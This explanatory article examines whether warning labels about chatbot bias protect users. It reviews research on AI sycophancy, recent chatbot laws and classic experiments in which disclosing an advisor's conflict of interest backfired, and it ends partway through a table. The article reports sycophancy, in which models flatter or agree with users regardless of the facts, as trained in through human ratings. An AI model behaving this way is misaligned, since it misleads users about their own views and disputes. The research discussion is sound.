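# Why telling users that a chatbot is biased may not protect them

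## What a bias disclosure is meant to do, and which ones chatbots carry

A bias disclosure is a statement that an advisor is or may be biased, made to the person receiving the advice (the advisee). The advisor can be a person or a chatbot. A broker makes a bias disclosure when she tells a client that she earns a commission on the fund she recommends. A company makes one when it puts a banner above its chatbot warning that the system tends to agree with its users. An advisor has a conflict of interest when the advisor gains from advice that is not best for the advisee. Disclosure is an attractive remedy for such conflicts because it costs little and forbids nothing. The broker keeps her commission, the client can still take her advice, and the regulator doesn't have to decide what good advice would have been.

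Lawmakers and companies have recently begun applying bias disclosure to chatbots, but it may not protect users. Researchers have run experiments on human advisors for two decades, with some discouraging results, and in 2026 several teams tested similar warnings on chatbots.

### The reasoning behind disclosure

Suppose a jar of coins is worth 18 dollars. The advisee has only glimpsed it and must guess its value. The advisor has had a good look, but he earns more the higher the advisee guesses, so he advises 24. If she trusts him, she writes down 24, which is 6 dollars too high. If she learns how he is paid, she estimates that his advice is about 6 dollars too high and writes down 18 instead. This is called discounting, which means giving advice less weight, or correcting it, because its source is known to be biased.

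The correction works only if she knows which way the bias runs and roughly how large it is. If the advice is too high by *b* and she takes off *c*, her remaining error is the distance between *b* and *c*, so the correction helps whenever *c* is more than zero and less than twice *b*. With a bias of 6 dollars, taking off any amount between 0 and 12 dollars helps. Taking off 2 brings her to 22, which is an improvement. Taking off 12 brings her to 12, which is as far below the truth as the advice was above it. A mistake about direction is worse. If she thinks the advisor wants a low guess and adds 6, she writes down 30 and doubles her error.

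She could also discount the advice without knowing how it is biased, by leaning less on it and more on her own first guess. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If her first guess was $14, a weight of 1 would take her to the advisor's $24. A weight of 0.4 would move her $4 of the $10 distance, which happens to land her on $18, and a weight of 0 would leave her at $14, ignoring the advisor's information entirely. This method requires a first guess that the advisor has not shaped.

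But disclosure may also change how the advisor and the advisee behave. An advisor who expects a discount can inflate the advice to offset it (strategic exaggeration), and in the coin-jar experiment behind this example, advisors did give more inflated advice after disclosure. An advisor may also feel freer to give biased advice once the advisee has been warned (moral licensing). The advisee may follow advice she distrusts because rejecting it would imply that the advisor is corrupt (insinuation anxiety). If the advisor raises the advice to 32 dollars and the advisee still subtracts only 6, her estimate is 26 dollars, which is off by 8. Without the disclosure, it would have been off by 6. An outcome like this, which is worse for the advisee with the disclosure than without it, is called a backfire.

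### Sycophancy and where it comes from

The chatbot bias that most concerns regulators is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when that is not warranted. In ordinary English, a sycophant praises powerful people insincerely for personal gain, but AI researchers have mostly dropped motive from the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) explains that experimenters can seldom observe intent in a model, so they treat sycophancy as a pattern in its outputs.

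The usual explanation for the pattern is training. Developers refine a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare its answers, sometimes just by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Typically a second model then learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. But people tend to like hearing that they are right, so an answer can earn a high rating by being either correct or agreeable. A coalition of US Attorneys General (2025) gave the same account in a letter to AI companies, and added that relying heavily on thumbs-up data can make outputs more sycophantic than the developer intended. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic.

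Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Of those surveyed, 74.5% thought that users prefer sycophantic answers, and 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems.

They agreed much less on what it is. Ye and colleagues first reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through subtler means such as framing, omission and tone. The table shows how many papers studied each behaviour; one paper can count in several cells.

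| What the model responds to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Position: checkable claims | Abandons or contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting the user's false premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts the user's opinion or moral stance (30) | Favours the user's leaning by framing, hedging or leaving out alternatives (16) |
| Person: abilities and character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) |
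| Person: emotions | Endorses the user's feelings whether or not they are warranted (11) | Puts comfort first and avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

The 106 experts then rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Their combined ratings gave a stable ordering, but individual experts agreed poorly with one another. The reliability of a single rater was 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For behaviour towards the user's position, open and subtle forms had nearly the same average ratings, 1.13 and 1.20. For behaviour towards the user as a person, the two forms differed greatly. Unwarranted praise, the open form, scored 1.74, while deferential language, the subtle form, scored 0.21, close to neutral.

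The disagreement affects how models are ranked. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing in requests for personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. Warnings have the same problem. A user who has read that the chatbot may agree with her will probably watch for "you're right", and may well miss an answer that never says so but leaves out the other side of the quarrel.

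### How this differs from a paid advisor's conflict

A sycophantic chatbot only loosely fits the definition of a conflicted advisor. Nobody pays it for a particular answer, but its developer benefits when satisfied users return. The attorneys general evidently see a conflict there, since they demand that companies separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety.

The larger difference is in the direction of the bias. The jar advisor always wants a higher guess, so every advisee can learn the direction of his bias from one sentence about his pay. A sycophantic chatbot's bias has no fixed direction, because it favours whatever the user already thinks. Two people on opposite sides of an argument can each come away with support. To correct for that, a user has to notice what opinion she revealed in her question and then argue against it.

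Relying less on the advice doesn't help much either. Suppose a woman has fallen out with her sister and thinks herself about 70% in the right. The chatbot's answer raises that to 95%. If she remembers the warning and disregards the chatbot completely, she is back at 70%. She has avoided the chatbot's influence, which is worth something. But if a fair observer would have said 40%, she still holds the opinion she needed advice about. The jar advisor's inflated estimate of 24 at least contained information about the jar, which the advisee could recover by subtracting the bias. An answer that would have favoured the user whatever the facts contains little information to recover.

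Users may also not want protection from a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. People who learn that a broker earns a commission have no reason to like the commission, whereas many users like agreement, and they may not spot it as an error when it matches what they already believe.

### Four kinds of notice

An identity label is a notice that says only that the user is dealing with an AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the label "This chatbot is AI, not human" in their experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Such a label doesn't give the direction or size of any bias. It can help only users who thought the chatbot was a person, or who hold views about AI that the reminder brings to mind.

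Ibrahim and colleagues wrote two versions of a sycophancy label, a notice that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The longer version added that such behaviour has been shown to harm people's social relationships and well-being. From either version, users learn that the bias is towards their own views, but not how strong it is or whether it affected the answer they are reading.

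A "sponsored" label marks a recommendation or an advertisement that somebody has paid for. It is the label most like the broker's disclosure, because the user can tell at once that the bias favours the sponsor's product. She must still find out for herself how much worse that product is than the alternatives.

An intent disclosure is a notice of what the chatbot has been instructed to make the user believe or do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested one on a chatbot that argued for political policies. Before the chat, participants saw a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions: the stance it would argue for, the method of persuasion, and an order to conceal the goal. Because this kind of notice requires that someone gave the chatbot a goal, it suits a campaign's or a shop's chatbot much better than an ordinary assistant, whose sycophancy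 is a by-product of training, not an instruction.

The notice that users of the large chatbots know best is a general warning about error. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have long displayed a short line near the input box stating that the system can make mistakes and that users should check what matters. It does not mention that the errors may lean in the user's favour. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them clearly and keep them separate from the answers. Such a label identifies the advertisement but does not indicate whether users should read the answer above it any differently.

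### What the law requires

Most of the legal duties now in force concern the identity label. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to design AI systems so that people are explicitly informed whenever they interact with one directly. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, though the law firm William Fry says the exception is narrow under the accompanying guidelines. Companies that break the transparency rules risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to another law firm, CMS.

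That duty does not cover a chatbot's goals. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, as a better model, though it does not govern chatbots. It requires advertisers to label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, where they use personal data to target people, explain the main logic behind the targeting.

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, 2025, *Companion chatbots*), signed on 13 October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI, and must repeat this and suggest a break at least every three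 hours. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The act contains nothing about sycophancy. New York had already adopted a similar rule in its 2025–26 budget, under which users of companion chatbots must be reminded at least daily, and again in chats of more than three hours, that they are not talking to a human (Gonzalez, 2025, *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*).

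New York has since gone beyond notices with Senate Bill 9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors, including outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". The ban also covers users whose age the operator has not checked, and the state can seek civil penalties of up to 25,000 dollars per violation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this bill and SB 243 as proposals for warning labels, but the New York bill does not include a label. Chatbots may still flatter or be sycophantic towards adults whose age the operator has verified, without any warning about sycophancy. The older requirement to remind users that the chatbot is not human stays in force.

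The bill also leaves "sycophancy" undefined, which matters because experts disagree widely about what it means. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made a similar complaint about several of the law's categories, asking where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

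California took a comparable step with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version described measures to stop chatbots from giving children overly sycophantic responses and from advertising products in conversation. The bill's wording, as quoted by Ye and colleagues, defines behaviour as excessively sycophantic if it is likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". To comply, a company would have to know which outputs have that effect, and the researchers object that the bill doesn't help companies work this out.

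The clearest official call for warnings about sycophancy itself is the attorneys general's letter of 9 December 2025. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) counts 42 signatories, who wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Two of the letter's sixteen demands are disclosures. The signatories want clear warnings about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" to be permanently visible on the screen where the user types, and they want companies to notify users promptly and directly if they "were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs". The permanent warning would be general, like familiar chatbot warnings. The notification would be new because it would concern a particular conversation the user had already had, and a company could send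 it only if it could reliably detect sycophancy. The letter is not a law, but its signatories argue that existing state law already obliges companies to warn users of applicable risks.

### How to tell whether a warning has worked

Experiments on warnings measure perception and influence. Perception is what users think of the chatbot, including how far they trust it, how objective it seems and whether they would use it again. Influence is how far the chatbot changes their beliefs, choices or intentions. A warning can change perception without changing influence. The jar advisee, for example, may judge the advisor dishonest and still write 24. A company that surveyed only her trust would conclude that its disclosure had worked. Ibrahim and colleagues report a similar gap between perception and influence for sycophancy labels, so a change in trust cannot by itself count as protection.

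Researchers compare results measured on different scales using the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average). Suppose unwarned advisees guess 22 dollars on average, warned advisees guess 21, and the standard deviation is 5 dollars. Then *d* is −1/5, or −0.2. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the guesses follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.2 means that 58% of warned advisees guess below the unwarned average, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

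Any such figure comes from a sample and might have been somewhat different with other people. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if researchers repeated the study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. With 700 people in each group, the number Ibrahim and colleagues set out to recruit, the interval around −0.2 runs from about −0.30 to −0.10. It excludes zero, so the warning very probably had an effect. With 100 people in each group, the interval runs from about −0.48 to +0.08, so the same average difference is compatible with a sizable effect, no effect, or even a slight effect in the wrong direction.

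A result that is "not significant" therefore does not show that a warning is useless. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to lie within bounds fixed in advance. Suppose the bounds are −0.15 and +0.15 and the measured effect is −0.02. With 700 people per group, the confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.08, which is within the bounds, so the experimenter can conclude that any effect is negligible by that standard. With 100 per group, it runs from −0.30 to +0.26, and she can conclude very little. Ibrahim and colleagues and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr both used bounds of ±0.15, which in the political experiment equaled 3.7 points on a 100-point attitude scale.

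## The coin-jar experiment: advisors exaggerated more once their conflict was disclosed

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the coin-jar experiment behind the earlier examples, which tested how disclosure affects advisees when advisors can also react to it. Much of the later debate about whether disclosure backfires starts from this experiment's result. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the design and figures in detail.

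### Six jars and three conditions

The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and seated them in cubicles, six to ten at a time. They randomly assigned each student to be an advisor or an advisee for six rounds, each with a different jar of coins. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06, averaging $18.16.

In each round, the advisors examined the jar closely, knowing that it held between 10 and 30 dollars. Each advisor wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each advisee. The advisees then saw the jar from about three feet away, for about ten seconds, while the experimenter carried it across the room and back. After that, they wrote down their own estimates. Because of the shuffling, advisees didn't know whose advice they had, so advisors couldn't build a reputation.

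Advisees always earned more for accuracy. An estimate within 50 cents of the true value paid $5, and the pay fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, down to zero. Some advisors earned money on the same scale for their advisee's accuracy. The others earned money only when the advisee guessed too high, from $1 for an estimate 50 cents to $1 above the true value up to $5.50 for one more than $5 above it. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid everyone for it, plus a flat $7.50.

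Advisors also wrote down their private estimate of each jar's value, with a bonus of up to 2 dollars for accuracy. This let the researchers compare what an advisor believed with what he told the advisee.

The experiment had three conditions. With aligned pay, the advisor earned more if the advisee's estimate was accurate, and a note under the advice said so. With a hidden conflict, the advisor earned more if the estimate was high, but the form did not mention this. With a disclosed conflict, a line in large, bold, underlined type said that the advisor's pay depended on how high the advisee's estimate was. The advisee learned which way the advice was biased, but not by how much.

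### Better-paid advisors and worse-paid advisees

| Average per round | Aligned pay | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advisee's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Advisee's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Advisee's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
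| Advisor's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with a hidden conflict inflated their private estimates by about $3.30. Advisors with a disclosed conflict inflated theirs by about $7.10, more than twice as much, and the difference was statistically significant. It didn't come from a few extreme cases. Roughly 70% of the advisors in the disclosed condition exaggerated more than the average advisor in the hidden one. (The researchers left out two suggestions from a single advisor in the disclosed condition, one of 1 cent and one of $4,000.)

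When the conflict was disclosed, the average advice rose by $4.00 but the average estimate rose by only $1.33, so advisees discounted the advice by a further $2.67, about two-thirds of the increase. That fraction is rough, because neither the rise in estimates nor the increase in discounting was statistically significant.

The warned advisees' estimates averaged $18.14, almost exactly the true average, because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. The typical error was 30% larger with disclosure than without, a clearly significant difference. The advisees' pay fell by 21%, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.052), and the advisors' pay rose by 24% (*p* = 0.07). Disclosure therefore backfired by the definition used here, though the evidence that advisees lost money is weaker than the evidence that their estimates were less accurate.

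Nearly everyone underestimated the jars. Even the advisors with aligned pay, who had no reason to lie, privately valued them at only $15.62. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth than honest advice, and an advisee who sensibly marked it down could move away from the right answer. Cain recalculated the results as if each jar were worth the aligned advisors' average estimate. Measured this way, disclosure raised the advisees' typical error from $4.52 to $6.20 and cut their pay from $1.89 to $1.42, and both differences were significant. The recalculation is reasonable, but it measures error against people's estimates instead of the jars' actual values. Repeating the experiment with something people could value more accurately would be more convincing.

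### The same result with house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, ran this experiment with houses in Pittsburgh. Advisees estimated what four houses near the university had sold for, using a photograph, a map and basic facts such as floor area and number of bedrooms. Advisors had the same information, plus each house's tax-assessed value and the sale prices of comparable homes. Each advisee kept the same advisor for all four houses, and advisors copied out the disclosure by hand, which made it hard to overlook. Cain's dissertation reports an experiment of this design with 261 participants.

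The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Advisors with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested about $255,000. Advisees' estimates also rose, from about $221,000 when the conflict was hidden to about $230,000 when it was disclosed. Disclosure therefore raised the advice by about $19,000, and advisees discounted a little more than half of that increase.

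This time the discounting was statistically significant and moved people towards the truth, but disclosure still reduced their earnings from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, a significant drop of more than a third. Advisees with honest advisors earned $1.86. The house-price experiment removes the main doubt about the coin-jar experiment, because its inflated advice was clearly further from the truth than the honest advice.

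In the last three rounds with the jars and the last two with the houses, everyone learned the true value of the previous or current item. This feedback didn't help the advisees, though a few rounds is little time to learn how an advisor behaves.

### Why the advice got worse

The researchers proposed two explanations. The first is strategic exaggeration, in which the advisor inflates his advice to offset how much he expects the advisee to discount it. If he isn't sure how suspicious the advisee will be, he may inflate it further to be safe.

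Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, admit that exaggerating more after disclosure isn't quite logical for a completely selfish advisor. If higher advice pays better, he should already have been giving the highest advice he could get away with. The coin-jar advisors seem not to have done this. Those with a hidden conflict thought the jars were worth $16.79 on average, so they needed the advisee to write down nearly $22 to earn the top rate. Yet they advised only $20.16, which would have fallen short even if she had followed it exactly. Either they were afraid of not being believed or they were reluctant to mislead someone that badly.

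Moral licensing, the second explanation, depends on that reluctance. Most advisors want to make money but also feel some duty to the person they are advising, which limits how much they bias their advice. Once the advisee has been warned, misleading her can feel more like bluffing at poker, where everyone knows the rules. Advisors who never felt that duty have no such restraint to lose, so disclosure should do the most damage among the fairly decent ones.

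The 2011 paper tested the two explanations separately. In one study, many of the advisors who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, as strategic exaggeration predicts. But a smaller group made theirs less biased, because they expected that an advisee who knew about the conflict would dismiss anything obviously inflated. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint. Whether a strategic advisor exaggerates or holds back therefore depends on whether they expect the advisee to discount the advice somewhat or ignore it.

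In another study, participants judged giving deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues consider this strong evidence for moral licensing. The finding is good evidence of what people find excusable, but people don't always do what they would excuse, and this study can't show how much of the extra $4.00 in the coin-jar advice was due to moral licensing.

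Neither explanation applies directly to a chatbot. A banner above the chat window doesn't change the model's answers unless the developer also puts the banner's wording into the model's instructions or training. But a company that thinks of its users as warned may feel less pressure to reduce the model's sycophancy, which would be moral licensing by the developer rather than the advisor.

### Why the advisees corrected too little

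The advisees' half of the problem carries over to chatbots more easily, since it needs only a person who has read some biased advice. The researchers' main explanation for it is anchoring, the tendency of a numerical judgement to stay close to whatever number a person has just considered. Cain describes a demonstration by Russo and Schoemaker. Take the last three digits of your phone number, add 400, and treat the result as a year. Was Attila the Hun defeated in Europe before or after that year? In what year was it, then? People's answers followed their phone numbers, although nobody thinks a phone number contains information about Attila. (The answer is 451.)

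Anchors also influence people when they come from someone with an obvious motive. In a mock trial by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, also described by Cain, the plaintiff's lawyer suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million to some jurors and $50 million to $150 million to others. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million, respectively, even though the judge had told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence.

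An advisee who reads a suggestion of 24 dollars may well think it is too high. She lowers it only until she reaches a figure that seems plausible, so her estimate stays at the upper end of what she could believe. In the coin-jar experiment, advisees also read the advice before they saw the jar, so they had no first guess of their own to return to.

Cain and Moore tested whether a warning can loosen an anchor. They gave 112 students questions such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, and offered chances of winning 100 dollars for accurate answers. Each student first considered a suggested answer that was 50% too high (422 million) or 50% too low (141 million). Before answering, each also read one of four warnings about the suggested answers:

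- they came from someone trying to make the student answer too high;
- they came from someone trying to make the student answer too low;
- they were random;
- they came from someone who might have wanted to sway the student, in a direction that the warning left open.

The boilerplate warning was meant to imitate a brokerage firm's. The suggestions had a large effect. Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those of students who saw low ones. The warnings had no significant effect, and there was no detectable difference between warnings that named the direction of the bias and boilerplate ones.

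This result is discouraging for anyone drafting a label, but the test was weak. With two suggestions and four warnings, there were only about 14 students for each of the eight combinations. A sample that small could easily have missed a warning that reduced the anchor's effect by a third. Cain calls the experiment "unwritten", and it takes up only one paragraph of the dissertation. Showing that the warnings were useless would require an equivalence test on a much larger sample.

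Anchoring is probably not the only reason advisees discount too little. Suppose an advisee knew that advisors inflate by about $3.30 when their conflict is hidden, and subtracted exactly that amount, unaffected by anchoring. If her advisor's conflict has been disclosed, he has added $7.10, and her estimate is still $3.80 too high. To get it right, she has to know how advisors respond to disclosure as well as how they respond to money. The jar and house experiments can't separate this ignorance from anchoring. The difference matters a lot in practice, because better information would correct the ignorance but might do little about the anchor. In the fourth study of the 2011 paper, people did discount biased advice more when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

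### Experiments in which disclosure did no harm

Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. They also tested explanations for the earlier result by asking advisors how they expected the other person to react to their advice, which makes it possible to tell a strategic response from a moral one. The advisors didn't expect disclosure to change much, so they had little reason to exaggerate strategically. Nor did they find deception more acceptable after disclosure, which contradicts the moral-licensing study.

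Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, objected that coin-jar advisees had to rely on their advisor and couldn't do anything about bad advice. Real investors can keep their money and can sometimes sue. Their experiment paired 202 students as advisor and advisee for a single interaction. The advisee had 100 points, worth 10 dollars, and could invest any number of them. Her investment doubled if she predicted a hidden number to within 10, and halved otherwise. She knew the number was between 1 and 100, while the advisor knew it was between 26 and 50, so his honest advice was the midpoint, 38. He earned a bonus of 40% of the number she predicted, but only if she invested.

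The experiment varied whether the advisee knew about the bonus and whether she could punish the advisor. If she chose to punish him and then lost money, she gave up 10 points and got nothing back, and he lost 25 points if his advice had been more than 10 away from the true number.

| Condition | Average distance of advice from 38 | Advisee's average error | Advisee's average payoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
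| Conflict hidden, no sanctions | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Conflict hidden, sanctions | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Conflict disclosed, no sanctions | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Conflict disclosed, sanctions | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Disclosure combined with sanctions helped by improving the advice, not by making advisees better at correcting it. In all four conditions, their predictions differed from what the advisor had told them by an average of only 3 to 8 points. The threat of punishment mattered more than punishment itself, since only 15% of the advisees who knew about the conflict chose to punish. Without sanctions, 22% of advisees didn't invest when the conflict was disclosed, whereas everyone invested when it was hidden. Church and Kuang think the risk of losing the investment kept the advisors from exaggerating more.

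In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) first reproduced the coin-jar result, with advisors giving more biased reports after disclosure. But as participants gained experience and advisors had reputations to protect, the effect shrank and sometimes reversed, with disclosure leading to less biased reports. They also found that leaving the conflict undisclosed could help advisors form a reputation.

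### Did these advisors face unrealistic exposure?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the advisor is lying. Koch and Schmidt gave their advisors a very narrow range for the true value. Many gave advice outside that range, and the feedback often exposed them before the next round. In Church and Kuang's experiment, if the advisee had chosen to punish and had lost money, an advisor who strayed too far automatically lost his 25 points, without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

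Cain and Banker contrast this with a doctor who consults for a drug company and prescribes its painkiller. The drug may be a reasonable choice, the doctor probably believes it is, and if the patient does badly, there are many other possible causes. The coin-jar advisor also had what they call plausible deniability, because suggesting 24 dollars for a jar worth 18 could be an honest mistake. They think being warned that your doctor might be biased is very different from learning that your doctor lies to you.

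This criticism of the remedies is persuasive. Church and Kuang concede that most advisors face a weaker threat than guaranteed punishment, and the earlier review by Loewenstein and colleagues makes a similar point about feedback. Much of what people ask chatbots is even harder to check than a prescription. For example, a woman who asks who was right in a quarrel with her sister will never find out whether the answer was correct.

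The reply defends the original finding less successfully. It doesn't explain why advisors weren't more biased in Church and Kuang's third condition, where the conflict was disclosed and nobody could punish them. Their average distance from honest advice was 15, against 20 when the conflict was hidden. But the comparison involves only 54 advisors, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −15 to +5, so a modest increase in bias remains possible. The reply also doesn't address Ismayilov and Potters.

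Cain and Banker stress that most real bias is unintentional, but coin-jar advisors with a disclosed conflict exaggerated knowingly. They privately valued the jars at about $17 and told their advisees $24, although the advisees couldn't prove that this was deliberate. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug isn't holding back an exaggeration that disclosure could release. Cain and Banker suggest that advisors may relax their self-restraint without intending to, and perhaps they do, but the experiments don't test that. They show that disclosure can make deliberate exaggeration worse when it is hard to detect, but they give much less reason to expect the same from honest people with a bias they haven't noticed.

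*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) came closer to settling the question of reputation, because its advisors had a reputation to lose but could still lie deniably. In each round, advisees saw the star ratings of two advisors, picked one, and read that advisor's estimates for two jars of coins, A and B. They then chose a jar, received its value, and rated the advisor from one to five stars. Advisors earned 75 cents for each advisee who picked them, and another 50 cents if that advisee chose jar A. They had reason to protect their ratings, since an extra star over the rival raised an advisor's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points. The experiment had 72 participants, half of them advisors, and ran for 29 rounds.

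When the conflict was hidden, advisors were honest on average, valuing a jar about the same whether it appeared as A or as B. When advisees knew about the bonus, advisors valued the same jar 52 cents higher as A than as B. So concern for their reputation had been enough to keep advisors honest, and disclosure weakened that effect. The difference is small, about 3% of the average jar's value, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. It is significant in a simple comparison (*p* = 0.01) but only marginally so after accounting for the many estimates each advisor made (*p* = 0.099). The bonus was also small compared with the fee for being picked, and with a larger bonus, advisors might have inflated their estimates for jar A even without disclosure.

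Given the same pair of estimates, advisees who knew that the advisor earned extra from jar A were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose that jar. This is harder to explain by anchoring or by ignorance of the advisor's tactics. Deck and Tracy suggest that these advisees didn't fully grasp what the conflict implied, and that some wanted to help the advisor earn the bonus.

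## The die-roll and physician studies: less trust, but not less compliance

The coin-jar advisees didn't know whose advice they were reading, so they could ignore it without offending anyone. People usually know who is advising them, and they often have to answer while the advisor waits. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) brought advisor and advisee face to face. Disclosure also backfired there, but in a different way, with advisees trusting the advice less but following it more.

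### A reward for recommending the worse die

The researchers recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired each advisor with a stranger, the advisee, who had to choose which of two dice to roll. Each die had its own list of six prizes. The best prize on die A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing on die B was worth more than about $5. In a pilot with 49 other people, 98% preferred die A. Its prizes were worth about $15 more in total, so choosing die B cost an advisee around $2.50 per roll on average. Advisees could see both lists, so they didn't need an advisor to tell them which die was better.

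The advisor wrote a recommendation before meeting the chooser, handed it to her, and watched her circle her choice. Some advisors had no conflict of interest and got their own roll whatever she chose. The others got a roll only if she chose die B. Some of these conflicted advisors had to copy out a statement explaining this and saying that it was in their interest for her to choose B. The rest were told not to mention the conflict.

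When advisors had no conflict, 93% recommended die A, and 93% of advisees chose it. Most conflicted advisors recommended die B, whether or not they disclosed the conflict. Among advisees who got this bad advice, 21 of 40 (52.5%) followed it when the advisor didn't disclose the conflict, compared with 29 of 36 (81%) when the advisor did. These figures leave out advisees whose advisor recommended die A, and disclosure might have affected which advisors did that. But among all advisees with a conflicted advisor, the share choosing die B was still higher with disclosure (76%) than without it (42%).

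Advisees then answered questions away from the advisor, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among those who had received bad advice, advisees whose advisor had made a disclosure agreed less that he had put their interests first (2.86 against 3.35 without disclosure) and were less pleased with their choice. They also agreed more that they had wanted to help him (3.44 against 3.03) and that refusing his recommendation was or would have been uncomfortable (3.14 against 2.57). They didn't think advisors who disclosed were more honest, so they weren't rewarding them for honesty.

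Disclosure also seems to have eased the advisors' consciences. Advisors whose advisees took die B could roll either die themselves. Die A was chosen by 62% of those who had disclosed their conflict and 33% of those who had hidden it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisors who hid their conflict chose die B to persuade themselves that it was a reasonable recommendation, while those who had disclosed felt no need to. This fits moral licensing, but the result comes from 50 advisors, and the difference was smaller and not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

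The main result held up better. The second experiment, mostly with students in North Carolina, raised the top prize to $50 and doubled the cost of choosing die B to about $5 a roll. Disclosure raised compliance with bad advice from 36% to 82%. In the sixth experiment, each list included a mystery prize that only the advisor knew about, which gave him some expertise. Disclosure there raised compliance from 64% to 87%.

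### What reduced the effect

The researchers' explanation is that an advisor who discloses that he gains if the advisee chooses B seems to be asking her to choose B, and it is hard to refuse him to his face. They call this the panhandler effect, after people who give money to a beggar in front of them but would have crossed the street to avoid being asked.

The advisees' ratings are only modest evidence for this, because they came after the choice. Someone who had taken the worse die might well explain her choice to herself as a wish to help. The other experiments are better evidence because they varied the social situation while advisees learned the same facts about the conflict.

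| Experiment | Conflict hidden | Advisor discloses it | Experimenters disclose it in a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic design | 53% | 81% | |
| 2. Larger prizes | 36% | 82% | |
| 3. Source of the disclosure | | 84% | 52% |
| 4. What the advisor knows | | 92% | 72% if the advisor knows of the note, 47% if not |
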